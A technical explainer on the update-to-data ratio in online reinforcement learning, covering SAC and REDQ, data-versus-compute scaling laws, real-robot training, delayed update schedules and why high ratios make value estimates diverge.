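# High update-to-data ratios in online reinforcement learning: sample efficiency, stability and pre-trained policies

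## The update-to-data ratio and why extra updates can save data

The update-to-data (UTD) ratio is the number of training updates an agent makes per step of new experience in online reinforcement learning. At a ratio of 20, for example, it makes twenty updates per step. The agent is a program that chooses actions and learns a task by attempting it and receiving numerical rewards. It alternates between gathering experience and training neural networks on that experience. Many papers write "replay ratio" instead of UTD ratio, and *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey of the field, treats the two terms as equivalent.

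Researchers are interested in the ratio because experience can be expensive to collect. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a small four-legged robot to walk in 160,000 steps, or about two hours of real time, and somebody had to reset the robot whenever it fell or drifted too far. A three-fingered robotic hand needed 300,000 steps and 20 hours to learn to turn a valve from camera images. An agent that reaches the same performance in fewer steps has better sample efficiency. Extra updates on old experience are an attractive way to improve sample efficiency when an hour of a robot's time costs more than an hour of a computer's.

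### The agent, the critic and the TD loss

At each step, the agent observes the state s of its environment and picks an action a using its policy π, a rule that maps states to actions, usually with some randomness. The environment then returns a reward r and a next state s′. Together, (s, a, r, s′) make up a transition, and a run of transitions from a starting state to an end is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The agent aims for a policy with a high expected return.

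Most work on the UTD ratio concerns agents that estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. It obeys a simple consistency rule: the value now equals the reward now plus γ times the value at the next step. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned a version of this rule into a training signal for a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, which learned Atari 2600 games from the pixels on the screen. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, write the loss for a Q-network with weights θ as

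L(θ) = E[ (r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) − Q_θ(s, a))² ]

Here E is an average over stored transitions, and a′ is the action the current policy would choose in s′. The quantity r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) is the temporal-difference (TD) target, and the TD error is this target minus the current estimate Q_θ(s, a). Suppose the reward is 0, the network's estimate for the current state is 7, and the estimate for the next state is 10. With γ = 0.99, the target is 9.9 and the error is 2.9, so a gradient step moves the estimate from 7 toward 9.9.

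The target includes another of the network's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. In supervised learning, by contrast, the targets are fixed before training begins, as Mnih and colleagues point out. If the target were computed with the same weights being trained, every update would also change the target. The usual remedy is a target network, written Q̄, which is a copy of the Q-network that changes more slowly.

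A replay buffer stores transitions, typically the most recent million, and each update trains on a random batch of them. Random batches break up the strong correlation between consecutive steps and average over many past behaviours. Replay also lets the agent reuse transitions, which matters most for rare events. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) lists the repeated use of rare experience among the benefits of replay. Because earlier versions of the policy collected the data, learning about the current policy from it is off-policy learning. The TD loss permits this because its target uses the action the current policy would take in s′, regardless of which policy chose a. On-policy algorithms need fresh samples for nearly every update, which leaves little room to raise the ratio.

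Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues ran on their robots, is the usual starting point for work on high ratios. A robot's actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles, so the agent cannot score every possible action and take the best. SAC therefore trains two kinds of network, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor, or policy, that chooses actions. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness in the actor's choices, weighted by a temperature α, which encourages exploration. One round of SAC runs as follows.

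1. The actor picks an action, the environment responds, and the agent stores the transition in a buffer of up to a million.
2. The agent draws 256 transitions at random from the buffer.
3. For each, it samples a next action a′ from the actor and computes the target r + γ(Q̄(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)). SAC keeps two critics and puts the smaller of their two target estimates into this formula, to counter a tendency to estimate too high. Both critics then take a gradient step towards the target.
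4. The actor takes a gradient step towards actions that the critics score highly, with the randomness bonus included.
5. The agent adjusts α and moves each target network 0.5% of the way towards its critic.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one update, and in the published settings SAC performs one update per environment step. At a UTD ratio of 20, the agent goes through steps 2 to 5 twenty times before it acts again.

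### What counts as an update

Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, define the ratio as the number of gradient updates per environment transition. For a full buffer, it equals the age of the oldest policy in the buffer, measured in updates since that policy acted, divided by the buffer's capacity. The 2015 version of DQN updated once every four actions, a ratio of 0.25, so the oldest data in its buffer of one million transitions was 250,000 updates old. At a ratio of 20, the oldest data in a full buffer of the same size would be 20 million updates old.

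The definition does not specify which network's updates to count. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, set the ratio to 20 for their algorithm REDQ, which trains a group of critics to keep the value estimates steady. That figure counts only critic updates. They updated the actor once per environment step to isolate the effect of extra critic training. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, repeat the actor's update as well, so at a nominal ratio of 20 their actor trains twenty times as often as REDQ's. Chen and colleagues also ran SAC at a ratio of 20 with and without the slower actor schedule, known as policy delay, on four simulated walking and hopping bodies. SAC did better with the delay on all four, while REDQ did better with it on two and slightly worse on the other two. REDQ updates all ten of its critics each time, so a ratio of 20 means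 200 critic-network updates per environment step. Below, σ, Rybkin and colleagues' symbol for the ratio, means the number of rounds of critic updates per environment step, however many critics are updated in each round.

Parallel simulation also makes "per step" ambiguous. If 1,024 simulated robots each take one step and the learner then makes eight updates, the ratio is 8 per simulator call but 8/1,024, or about 0.008, per transition. *FlashNav* (2026), on fast training of robot navigation, counts updates per collected transition, which measures data reuse. A low ratio per transition need not mean poor learning. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a test on one navigation domain that increased the number of parallel copies while holding the total number of environment steps fixed. Each batch became larger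 and the updates fewer, and performance generally improved. In Atari, the ratio depends on whether actions or frames are counted. Agents usually act only on every fourth frame, so one update per four actions is one per sixteen frames.

The update-to-data ratio σ does not include batch size, which also affects how often the agent trains on each transition. With uniform sampling from a full buffer of N transitions, an update with batch size B draws each transition B/N times on average. A transition stays in the buffer for N environment steps, during which the agent makes σN updates, so the expected number of draws is σN × B/N = σB, whatever the size of the buffer. SAC draws each transition about 256 times, and REDQ, with the same batch size, about 5,120 times.

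Those are averages, and draw counts in short runs differ from them a lot. Chen and colleagues trained for at most 300,000 steps with a buffer that holds a million transitions, so nothing left the buffer and old data was drawn more often than new data. A transition from step t of a run of T steps gets roughly σB × ln(T/t) draws. For REDQ, that is about 21,000 draws for each transition already in the buffer at step 5,000, when updates began, and around 540 for one that arrived nine tenths of the way through the run.

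Whether each extra update draws a new batch also matters. *Higher Replay Ratio Empowers Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that several updates on the same batch could still improve performance, which surprised its authors. They drew a new batch for each update to avoid overfitting to a single one. SAC and REDQ also draw a new batch for each update.

These conventions make the early values of the ratio easier to compare, but those values are historical settings, not recommendations. MBPO, the model-based method in the table, comes from *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). It learns a simulator of the environment and trains SAC mostly on transitions the simulator generates.

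| Algorithm | Ratio | Batch | Average draws per real transition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2013 pseudocode | 1 | 32 | 32 | Mnih and colleagues |
| DQN, 2015 settings | 0.25 | 32 | 8 | Fedus and colleagues |
| SAC, 2018 | 1 | 256 | 256 | Haarnoja and colleagues |
| MBPO, 2019 | 20–40 | 256 | far below σB, as most of the batch is generated | *When to Trust Your Model* |
| REDQ, 2021 | 20 | 256 | 5,120 | Chen and colleagues |

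MBPO's figure counts policy updates, and a footnote adds that the critics need updates too. REDQ uses MBPO's value of 20 to make the comparison fair, but it trains only on real transitions, so it reuses its data far more heavily at the same ratio. High ratios have since become ordinary. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) describes 4 or more updates per step as common among top-performing agents, and Song and colleagues describe a trend towards about 20.

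### A chain of ten transitions

The argument for extra updates is that each TD update spreads information slowly. The target for a state combines the reward from one step with an estimate of the next state's value. If that estimate does not yet reflect a later reward, the updated value won't either. A single update therefore moves information about a reward back by about one transition, so a reward at the end of a long task needs many updates to affect the values of the earliest states.

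A simple example environment has ten states in a row. Each state has one action, which leads to the next state, and the tenth transition ends the episode. The last transition gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. There is no discounting, so the true value of every state is 1. The agent keeps its value estimates in a table that starts at zero. Each update uses one transition and, because the learning rate is 1, replaces the old estimate with the target. At the end of each episode, the agent updates the table in sweeps of ten that cover every transition once, and it computes all the targets in a sweep from the values in the table before that sweep.

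After the first episode, the buffer contains every transition in the environment. In the first sweep, the tenth state gets the correct target of 1. The ninth state's target is 0 plus the tenth state's old value, which was 0, so the ninth state stays at 0, as do all earlier states. The second sweep corrects the ninth state, the third corrects the eighth, and ten sweeps correct the whole chain.

At σ = 1, an episode of ten steps allows ten updates, which is one sweep. Each sweep corrects one more state, so the agent must walk the chain ten times. From the second walk onwards, it collects only copies of transitions it already has, and the new data helps only by allowing more updates. At σ = 10, the agent performs all ten sweeps after the first episode and needs no more data.

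| σ | Sweeps per episode | Episodes needed | Environment steps | Updates made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 200 |

Raising σ to as much as 10 adds no computation, because the agent makes the same 100 updates over fewer environment steps. Raising it further saves no more data, because the agent needs at least one full walk along the chain to learn it. At σ = 20 the agent makes 200 updates, and the second hundred change nothing.

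If the agent picked transitions at random and wrote each new value into the table at once, each draw would have a one-in-ten chance of picking the one useful transition. The agent would need ten draws per state on average and again 100 for the chain, so at σ = 10 it would finish after the first episode about 55% of the time. A sweep that ran backwards from the reward and used new values immediately would need only ten updates. An update that covered all ten transitions at once would be a full sweep, so a ratio of 1 would suffice. A batch larger than that would not help, since even a batch of thousands moves the reward back only one transition per update.

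Value changes spread much more slowly in SAC than in the tabular case. The learning rate is 0.0003 instead of 1, and the target networks close only 0.5% of the gap to the critics per update, so they need about 138 updates to absorb half of a change. At σ = 1, it therefore takes about 138 environment steps before the target for the preceding state reflects even half of the change. At σ = 20, it takes about seven.

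### Which assumptions fail

The chain's first episode contains all the information about the task, which is rare in real tasks. When outcomes are random or there are many actions, the buffer holds only a sample of what can happen, and extra updates fit that sample more and more closely. Rybkin and colleagues describe the resulting form of overfitting, in which the TD error may be low on the buffer but not on the states that the next policy visits. The risk is greatest at the start of training. Chen and colleagues collected 5,000 random steps before the first update because SAC at a ratio of 20 could easily diverge completely if it began training on very little data. Extra updates also cannot spread a reward that the agent has not yet found.

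The example also has a fixed policy, because each state offers only one action. SAC's actor changes with every update, so the correct Q-values change too, and estimates that were accurate may become wrong. Worse, the action a′ in the target comes from the current actor, which may select an action that no stored transition tried in that state. The target then depends on the critic's guess at that action's value, and repeated updates reuse this guess, which only new data can correct.

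An agent that stores its estimates in a table can change one entry without affecting the others, but a neural network shares its weights among all states, so an update that improves one estimate can make others worse. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best policy in its class in the tabular case, but the proof does not extend to the networks they train in practice. Mnih and colleagues had already cited earlier work in which Q-learning with nonlinear networks diverged. Rybkin and colleagues report that the constantly moving targets also contribute to plasticity loss, a decline in the network's ability to fit anything new.

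An experiment by Fedus and colleagues comes close to testing the prediction that, for a fixed number of updates, less data does no harm. They trained Rainbow, an improved DQN, on 14 Atari games with three random seeds each, keeping the total number of updates the same. With a buffer of one million transitions, raising the ratio from 0.25 to 2.5 gave the agent a tenth of the environment steps, and its median score relative to the standard agent fell by 56.8%. Lowering the ratio to 0.025 gave it ten times the data but raised the median by only 16.9%. So lack of data limited performance severely at 2.5 and mildly at 0.25. The comparison is confounded because, at a fixed buffer size, a higher ratio also means the buffer holds data from older policies, which hurt performance on most games.

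Plain SAC also has trouble in this range of ratios. On the one-legged Hopper task, *When to Trust Your Model* reports that SAC without generated data learned only marginally faster when it used the same range of ratios as MBPO. On the four-legged Ant task, Chen and colleagues found that SAC improved slightly at ratios of 5 and 10 and became much worse at 20. REDQ did best on Ant at 20, with the same buffer size, batch size and actor schedule, so the buffer evidently held more useful information than plain SAC could extract.

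## Choosing the ratio: data saved and computation spent

On the ten-state chain, raising σ to 10 saved data without extra computation. In real tasks, a higher ratio usually saves some data but uses more computation, and the saving shrinks as σ grows. A sensible choice therefore depends on how quickly the saving shrinks and on how many resources a step of experience takes compared with an update.

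Rybkin and colleagues measured how the saving shrinks on 12 simulated tasks with three algorithms. They ran SAC on four tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection in which simulated bodies such as Ant and Humanoid learn to run. On seven tasks from a similar collection, the DeepMind Control Suite, they ran BRO ("bigger, regularized, optimistic"), which trains a much larger network than SAC does. On the remaining task, in which a robot arm pushes an object in the Isaac Gym simulator, they ran Parallel Q-Learning (PQL), which learns from thousands of simulators at once. They tested ratios from 0.5 to 16 on OpenAI Gym, from 0.25 to 8 on DeepMind Control, and from 1/65,536 to 1/1,024 on Isaac Gym.

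For each ratio, they counted the environment steps an agent took to reach a target return, such as 700 on a scale where 1,000 is a reference score for the task. They also reduced the learning rate and batch size as σ rose, so their results describe agents with suitable settings at every ratio. Chen and colleagues kept the same settings at every ratio for plain SAC, which did so badly on Ant at a ratio of 20.

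### A floor plus a power law

The data an agent needs, D, falls as σ rises, but it falls towards a floor. The fitted law is

D(σ) = D_min × (1 + (σ/β)^−α)

D_min is the amount of data the agent would need even with unlimited updates. On the chain, it was one full walk of ten steps. In a harder task, it includes all the exploring the agent must do before its buffer contains the experience it needs. The second term in the brackets is the extra data needed, as a multiple of D_min. When σ equals β, this term is 1, so the agent needs twice the minimum. The exponent α sets how fast the term shrinks as σ increases.

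The published fits are α = 0.69 and β = 4.02 for OpenAI Gym, and α = 0.74 and β = 0.45 for DeepMind Control. The exponents are nearly the same, so each doubling of σ removes about 40% of the excess in both collections. But at σ = 1 the excess is 2.6 times the floor on OpenAI Gym and only 0.55 times the floor on DeepMind Control, so raising σ further can save much less data on DeepMind Control, relative to the floor.

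Rybkin and colleagues report a value of D_min for most tasks, such as 270,000 steps for Ant, but each value is the task's median data requirement over the ratios they tested, not a true minimum. They used the median to make the fit more robust. Multiplying these values by the bracket would therefore give misleading step counts. Comparing two ratios avoids the problem because D_min cancels. The table gives data and gradient steps relative to σ = 1, with gradient steps equal to σ times the data.

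| σ | OpenAI Gym: data | OpenAI Gym: gradient steps | DeepMind Control: data | DeepMind Control: gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 144% | 0.7× | 124% | 0.6× |
| 1 | 100% | 1× | 100% | 1× |
| 2 | 73% | 1.5× | 86% | 1.7× |
| 4 | 55% | 2.2× | 77% | 3.1× |
| 8 | 45% | 3.6× | 72% | 5.8× |
| 16 | 38% | 6.1× | not run | not run |
| Floor | 28% | unlimited | 64% | unlimited |

Suppose an agent needs 100,000 environment steps and 100,000 updates at σ = 1. On the OpenAI Gym curve, raising σ to 8 cuts the data to about 45,000 steps and increases the updates to about 359,000, which is 4.7 extra updates for each step saved. On the DeepMind Control curve, the agent needs 72,000 steps and 576,000 updates at σ = 8, or 17 extra updates for each step saved. On both curves, the number of extra updates per step saved grows as σ increases. Going from 8 to 16 on OpenAI Gym takes about 39 extra updates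 per step saved.

### The trade-off curve

Gradient steps are a rough measure of computation, since an update on a big network or a big batch takes longer. Rybkin and colleagues count floating-point operations instead and estimate the total as

C(σ) = 10 × N × B × σ × D(σ)

where N is the number of parameters in the critic and B is the batch size. A forward pass through a network takes about two operations per parameter for each transition in the batch, and a backward pass takes about four. A critic update needs three forward passes, to choose the next action, evaluate the target and evaluate the current estimate, and one backward pass, which makes ten. The formula leaves out the actor, which they update only once per environment step.

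The fitted batch size shrinks as σ rises, so the number of operations grows more slowly than the number of gradient steps. Raising σ from 1 to 8 takes about 1.8 times as many operations on OpenAI Gym and 2.2 times as many on DeepMind Control. Shrinking the batch may save less elapsed time than operations, since a small batch can leave much of a GPU idle.

Plotting C against D for every σ gives a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, along which using less data requires more computation. Someone with a fixed limit on computation should pick the highest ratio that stays within it. Someone with a fixed limit on data should pick the lowest ratio that reaches the target with that much data. If a lab can collect only 60% of the data that σ = 1 would need, the OpenAI Gym curve gives a ratio of about 3.2 and 1.9 times the gradient steps. On the DeepMind Control curve, every ratio needs at least 64%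 of that data, so the lab would need a better algorithm or more data.

Lowering the ratio soon stops being worthwhile on OpenAI Gym. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 raises the data requirement by 44% and cuts gradient steps by 28%, but the lower ratio works best with a larger batch, so the number of operations falls by only about 9%.

### Why the fits differ and how far they reach

The two curves differ in too many ways to say what caused the gap. BRO's network has 4.9 million parameters on DeepMind Control, and SAC's has 0.15 million on OpenAI Gym. A larger, better regularized network may learn more from each update, and would then be close to its floor at σ = 1. The tasks also differ. The seven DeepMind Control tasks include easy ones, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, along with a simulated dog and a humanoid, and one curve covers them all. Running SAC on the DeepMind Control tasks and BRO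 on the OpenAI Gym ones would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the tasks, but the experiments did not include those runs.

Rybkin and colleagues motivate the floor by the intrinsic difficulty of the task, but its fitted value also depends on the algorithm, since an agent that explores better would need less data at any ratio. The floor is also an extrapolation to infinitely many updates, not a measured value.

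They tested extrapolation only a factor of two to four beyond the fitted range. On OpenAI Gym, they fitted the learning-rate and batch-size rules on ratios from 1 to 8 and then used them at 0.5 and 16. They also refitted the data law without the two ratios that needed the most data, and again without the two that needed the most computation, and found that it still predicted the missing runs well. A ratio of 20 is just outside the range they ran with SAC, and a ratio of 100 is far outside it.

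The power law also applies only while training stays stable. D(σ) always falls as σ rises under the law, so the law cannot describe an agent that gets worse at high ratios, as plain SAC did on Ant. The paper leaves open whether the law has a theoretical basis and does not examine how the best ratio should change with network size.

### Putting a price on data

The trade-off curve shows which combinations of data and computation are possible. To choose among them, Rybkin and colleagues add the two costs into one budget:

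F = C + δD

Here δ is the amount of computation treated as equivalent to one environment step. It was chosen to reflect elapsed time, but it could reflect money instead. For a given target return, the best σ minimizes F.

The values of δ, the number of operations treated as equivalent to one environment step, are easier to compare when converted into updates. On OpenAI Gym, δ is 5 billion operations. At σ = 1, an update with a batch of about 400 takes about 0.6 billion, so a step is equivalent to about eight updates. On DeepMind Control, δ is 10 billion operations, but an update of the much larger BRO network takes about 26 billion, so a step is equivalent to about 0.4 updates. By that measure, a BRO agent should use a ratio below 1 on DeepMind Control, even though a ratio of 8 would still save data.

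With the data law in the formula, D_min multiplies the whole budget, so the σ that minimizes the budget depends only on the price of a step and the shape of the curve. The next table gives this σ for three prices, assuming for simplicity that the batch size stays fixed. Shrinking the batch at high ratios would reduce the computation per update and raise the best σ.

| Price of one environment step | Cheapest σ, OpenAI Gym fit | Cheapest σ, DeepMind Control fit |
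|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 updates | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 updates | 20 (beyond the tested range) | 8.3 |

The combined total of environment steps and updates changes little near its minimum. On the OpenAI Gym curve, if one step counts as ten updates, any σ between 2 and 10 gives a total within about 13% of the lowest, while σ = 1 and σ = 20 both give totals over 40% above it. To choose σ, it is therefore usually enough to estimate how many updates a step is worth to within a factor of about two.

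A larger budget allows a higher target return, and Rybkin and colleagues found that the best σ falls as the budget grows, again roughly as a power law. They fitted this rule without the two largest budgets, and it still predicted good ratios for them. They print the same constants for OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control, probably by mistake, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its exact slope. If a higher target only raised the minimum data needed, the best σ would not change. Since it falls, extra updates must be a poorer substitute for data at high returns than at low ones.

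### One robot or a thousand simulators

A physical robot can collect experience only as fast as it moves. A robot that acts ten times a second at a ratio of 20 needs 200 rounds of critic updates per second, or 20 per action. If the computer can finish those 20 rounds before the next action, the updates add no elapsed time, and the sum C + δD overstates the time required.

*A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) shows that the hardware of the time could support a ratio of 20 on a real robot. The A1, a four-legged robot, acted 20 times a second. After about a minute of random movement, the learner made 20 critic updates and one actor update between actions, so it needed 400 critic updates a second. The first JAX version managed 700 a second on a workstation but was too slow on the laptop used outdoors. Compiling all 20 updates into a single call raised the speed to 2,400 a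 second. The best PyTorch version allowed only 7.5 actions a second at this ratio, or 150 critic updates a second. At the robot's normal 20 actions a second, it could have kept up with a ratio of about 7.

In all four runs on flat ground, the robot learned to walk within 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of data and 20 minutes in total. It learned to cross a foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail with about the same amount of data. Haarnoja and colleagues' simpler robot needed 160,000 steps at a ratio of 1.

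The ratio explains only part of that gap. Smith and colleagues also limited how far each joint could move from its resting angle, and in simulation the agent made no progress without that limit. Their simulated comparison, with ten random seeds for each method, isolates the ratio better. SAC at a ratio of 20 learned faster than SAC at 1 but still took about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed. The high ratio helped most when the method also limited the critic's errors. REDQ needed about 5,000 fewer steps, and SAC with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the critic, did better still.

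When one graphics processor simulates a thousand robots in parallel, it produces a thousand transitions in almost the time it takes to produce one, so updates rather than data collection become the bottleneck. Rybkin and colleagues counted a step in Isaac Gym as 10,000 operations, a millionth of their figure for a step in DeepMind Control, and tested no ratio above 1/1,024 in Isaac Gym.

FlashSAC, a recent SAC variant (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), has a ratio nearly as low, about 0.002. It runs 1,024 simulators in parallel and makes two updates for every 1,024 new transitions. To compensate, it uses a batch of 2,048, a network of 2.5 million parameters and a buffer of 10 million transitions. By the σB rule, the agent draws each transition about four times on average, compared with 256 for the original SAC. A run of 50 million steps takes about 98,000 updates.

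The FlashSAC paper tested ratios from 0.5/1,024 to 8/1,024 on four simulated tasks, two with robot hands turning a cube and two with a walking humanoid. Lower ratios converged faster in elapsed time. The comparison does not show which ratio needs the fewest environment steps, but elapsed time matters more when a simulator generates steps quickly. The resulting policies also worked on a physical humanoid. FlashSAC learned to walk on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training in simulation, while PPO, the usual on-policy method for such robots, took about three hours.

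Kim and colleagues raised the ratio when data became scarcer. On 40 tasks that run a single simulator on a CPU, they set it to 1, about 500 times its value in the parallel setting, and cut the batch size to 512. With these settings, the same algorithm outperformed methods designed for sample efficiency.

Multi-agent training, in which several agents learn together, conventionally uses a ratio well below 1, collecting tens of frames for each gradient step. *Higher Replay Ratio Empowers Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that raising the ratio significantly improved sample efficiency for three multi-agent methods on six tasks from a StarCraft benchmark.

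### Saving the updates for later

With a single ratio, the agent spreads its updates evenly over the run. At a ratio of 20, it adds only one transition to the buffer between groups of 20 updates, so most of those updates train on almost the same data as before. Romeo, Macaluso and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPEQ* that it is better to let the buffer grow first and then train on it intensively.

SPEQ (Offline Stabilization Phases for Efficient Q-Learning) runs SAC at a ratio of 1. Every 10,000 environment steps, the agent stops acting and makes 75,000 updates to the critics on the fixed buffer, without updating the actor. The critics use dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, to keep their estimates from growing too high. Over a whole run, SPEQ averages 8.5 rounds of critic updates per environment step.

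The table shows averages over four OpenAI Gym tasks (Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d) with five seeds each, after 300,000 environment steps. The baselines include DroQ, which has two critics with dropout and layer normalization, and an update-to-data ratio of 20. The update counts include updates to every critic and the actor.

| Method | Updates, millions | Training time, minutes | Final score |
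|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ratio 1 | 0.9 | 91 | 2,894 ± 1,117 |
| SPEQ | 5.4 | 462 | 4,730 ± 871 |
| DroQ, ratio 20 | 12.3 | 963 | 4,673 ± 982 |
| REDQ, ratio 20 | 120 | 2,100 | 4,923 ± 806 |

SPEQ made 56% fewer updates than DroQ and finished in about half the time. Given the spread between runs, its score was indistinguishable from DroQ's or REDQ's. The saving against REDQ looks somewhat overstated, because the figure of 120 million updates for REDQ assumes 20 critics. Chen and colleagues' version has ten, which would give about 60 million. The measured times do not depend on that count.

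DroQ at a ratio of 9 makes about as many updates as SPEQ but spreads them evenly, and it scored significantly lower. So the timing of the updates seems to matter as well as their number. But some of SPEQ's advantage may come from tuning. Romeo and colleagues searched roughly a hundred combinations of phase length and frequency, and they tuned the length on Humanoid, one of the four tasks in the table.

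Their search also found that, on Humanoid, phases longer than 75,000 updates made performance worse, which they attribute to overfitting in the critics. Running a phase every 5,000 steps doubled the computation without improving the result, and waiting 50,000 steps or more between phases hurt performance. Without dropout, the agent did worse than plain SAC, so long bursts of updates need some protection for the critic, as a constant high ratio does. Updating the actor along with the critics during the phases brought no benefit, and updating the actor alone made performance collapse.

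On a physical robot, a schedule like this moves most of the computation out of the control loop. At the 2,400 updates a second that Smith and colleagues reached, a phase of 75,000 updates would take about half a minute and would occur about once every eight minutes of movement at 20 actions a second. Between phases, a much slower computer could keep up. Smith and colleagues found in simulation that updating after every step gave faster and more stable learning than saving all the updates for the end of an episode. SPEQ is consistent with this finding because it also updates at every step, in addition to these phases.

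### Batch reuse in language-model training

People who train language models with reinforcement learning also choose how many updates to make on each batch of new data, but the numbers are not comparable with σ. In the usual method, GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and is trained to make those that score above the group's average more likely. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle, using 8 and 16 updates per batch of responses. Training was stable at both settings. GRPO ended with a reward of 0.72 at 8 updates and 0.66 at 16, although the second run lasted twice as long, and their own variant reached 0.76 at both. They split each batch into separate parts, one per update, so the model trained on each response only once. GRPO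 also has no critic, so extra updates don't carry rewards back through a chain of estimates or feed a critic's errors into its own targets. The main risk is that the model drifts too far from the version that wrote the responses, and GRPO limits this by ignoring updates that would change a response's probability too much. That limit takes effect only after the first update on a batch, and with a single update per batch, GRPO eventually collapsed.

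## Why value estimates can grow without bound

At a ratio of 20, the critic trains on targets made from its own estimates twenty times for every new transition. Errors in those estimates don't cancel out, because estimates that are too high are more likely to end up in the targets. Suppose the next state offers two actions that are both worth exactly 0, and the critic's estimate for each is off by independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but Q-learning puts the larger of the two into the target, and the larger one is on average 0.56 too high. With ten such actions, the largest is on average 1.54 too high. Researchers call this upward bias overestimation.

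SAC does not compare a list of actions, but its actor produces the same bias because each update moves it towards actions the critics score highly, including those they overestimate. SAC reduces this bias by using the smaller of two critics' estimates. If the two critics' errors were independent, the bias would fall to −0.10 with two actions and 0.67 with ten. In practice, the critics train on the same data and targets, so their errors tend to be similar and taking the minimum removes less of the bias.

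Value estimates can grow without bound only if the errors in their targets get larger as the estimates do. If every target were instead too high by a constant 0.56, the errors would add up through bootstrapping, and with γ = 0.99 the Q-values would settle at a finite overestimate of about 56, which is still bad for the policy.

Value estimates are most likely to grow without bound because of errors in the values of actions that the actor picks but the buffer lacks. *MAD-TD* (2024) mainly investigates these errors. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bootstrapping spreads them to other estimates in agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

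*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) isolated this effect in a problem with a single state, where actions are numbers between −5 and 5 and the reward peaks at −2 and 2. SAC trained on a fixed buffer of actions between −3 and 0, which covered only one peak. With a randomness bonus α of 0.1, the critic overestimated actions outside the data, but the actor's choices were narrow enough that it rarely sampled them, and it learned the peak at −2. With α at 0.15, the actor's early choices spanned the whole range, so the critic had to evaluate unseen actions. Its estimates kept growing, and the actor followed them toward the positive end of the range until its behaviour bore no relation to the rewards. A fixed buffer is the extreme case of a high update-to-data ratio, since updates continue and no new data arrive.

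An online agent can correct such errors. If the critic overvalues an action, the actor tends to choose it, receives a lower reward than predicted, and the new transition pulls the estimate down. This takes time, because a given transition in a buffer of 100,000 appears in a batch of 256 only about once every 390 updates. During those updates, an agent with a ratio of 1 collects 390 new transitions, while an agent with a ratio of 20 collects about 20. At the higher ratio, errors therefore have many more updates to grow between new transitions that could correct them.

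### How a small error grows

Value estimates can grow without bound even when the critic has a single weight, w. Suppose each state has one numerical feature, and the critic estimates the state's value as w times that feature. The current state has feature 1 and the next state has feature 1.1, so the estimates are w and 1.1w. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of both states is 0 and the correct weight is 0.

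With γ = 0.99, the target for the current state is 0.99 × 1.1w = 1.089w, and the TD error is 0.089w. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update adds 0.00089w to the weight, which multiplies it by 1.00089. This raises the estimate, but it also raises the target, because the next state's value depends on the same weight. The gap widens slightly, so the next update is slightly larger.

The table shows how much the weight grows over 1,000 environment steps if the agent trains only on this transition. The last column gives the growth with SAC's target network.

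| Ratio | Updates | Growth without a target network | Growth with a target network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 5 | 5,000 | 85-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,300-fold | 19-fold |
| 20 | 20,000 | 5 × 10⁷-fold | 360-fold |

An initial weight of 0.01, a negligible error, grows to 0.024 at a ratio of 1 and to more than 500,000 at a ratio of 20. A higher ratio fits more updates into the same number of environment steps without changing what each update does, so growth that would go unnoticed at a ratio of 1 becomes ruinous at 20.

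The target network slows the growth by about two thirds per update but does not stop it. A target network that changes more slowly would slow the growth further and give steadier targets, but the targets would be older. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) calls this a trade-off between stability and recency. A high update-to-data ratio weakens the target network's protection because the target network catches up with the critic in fewer environment steps.

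Training on what happens after the second state would stop the growth. If the episode ends there with a reward of 0, the target for that state is 0, and one update multiplies the weight by 0.988, which undoes the growth from nearly 14 updates on the first transition. If the second state instead leads back to itself forever, its target is 99% of its own estimate. Each update then shrinks the weight by only about 0.012%, so it takes more than seven of them to offset one update on the first transition. An agent that learns from its current policy's own behaviour would make many more than seven for each update on the first transition, because it would spend nearly all its time in the second state.

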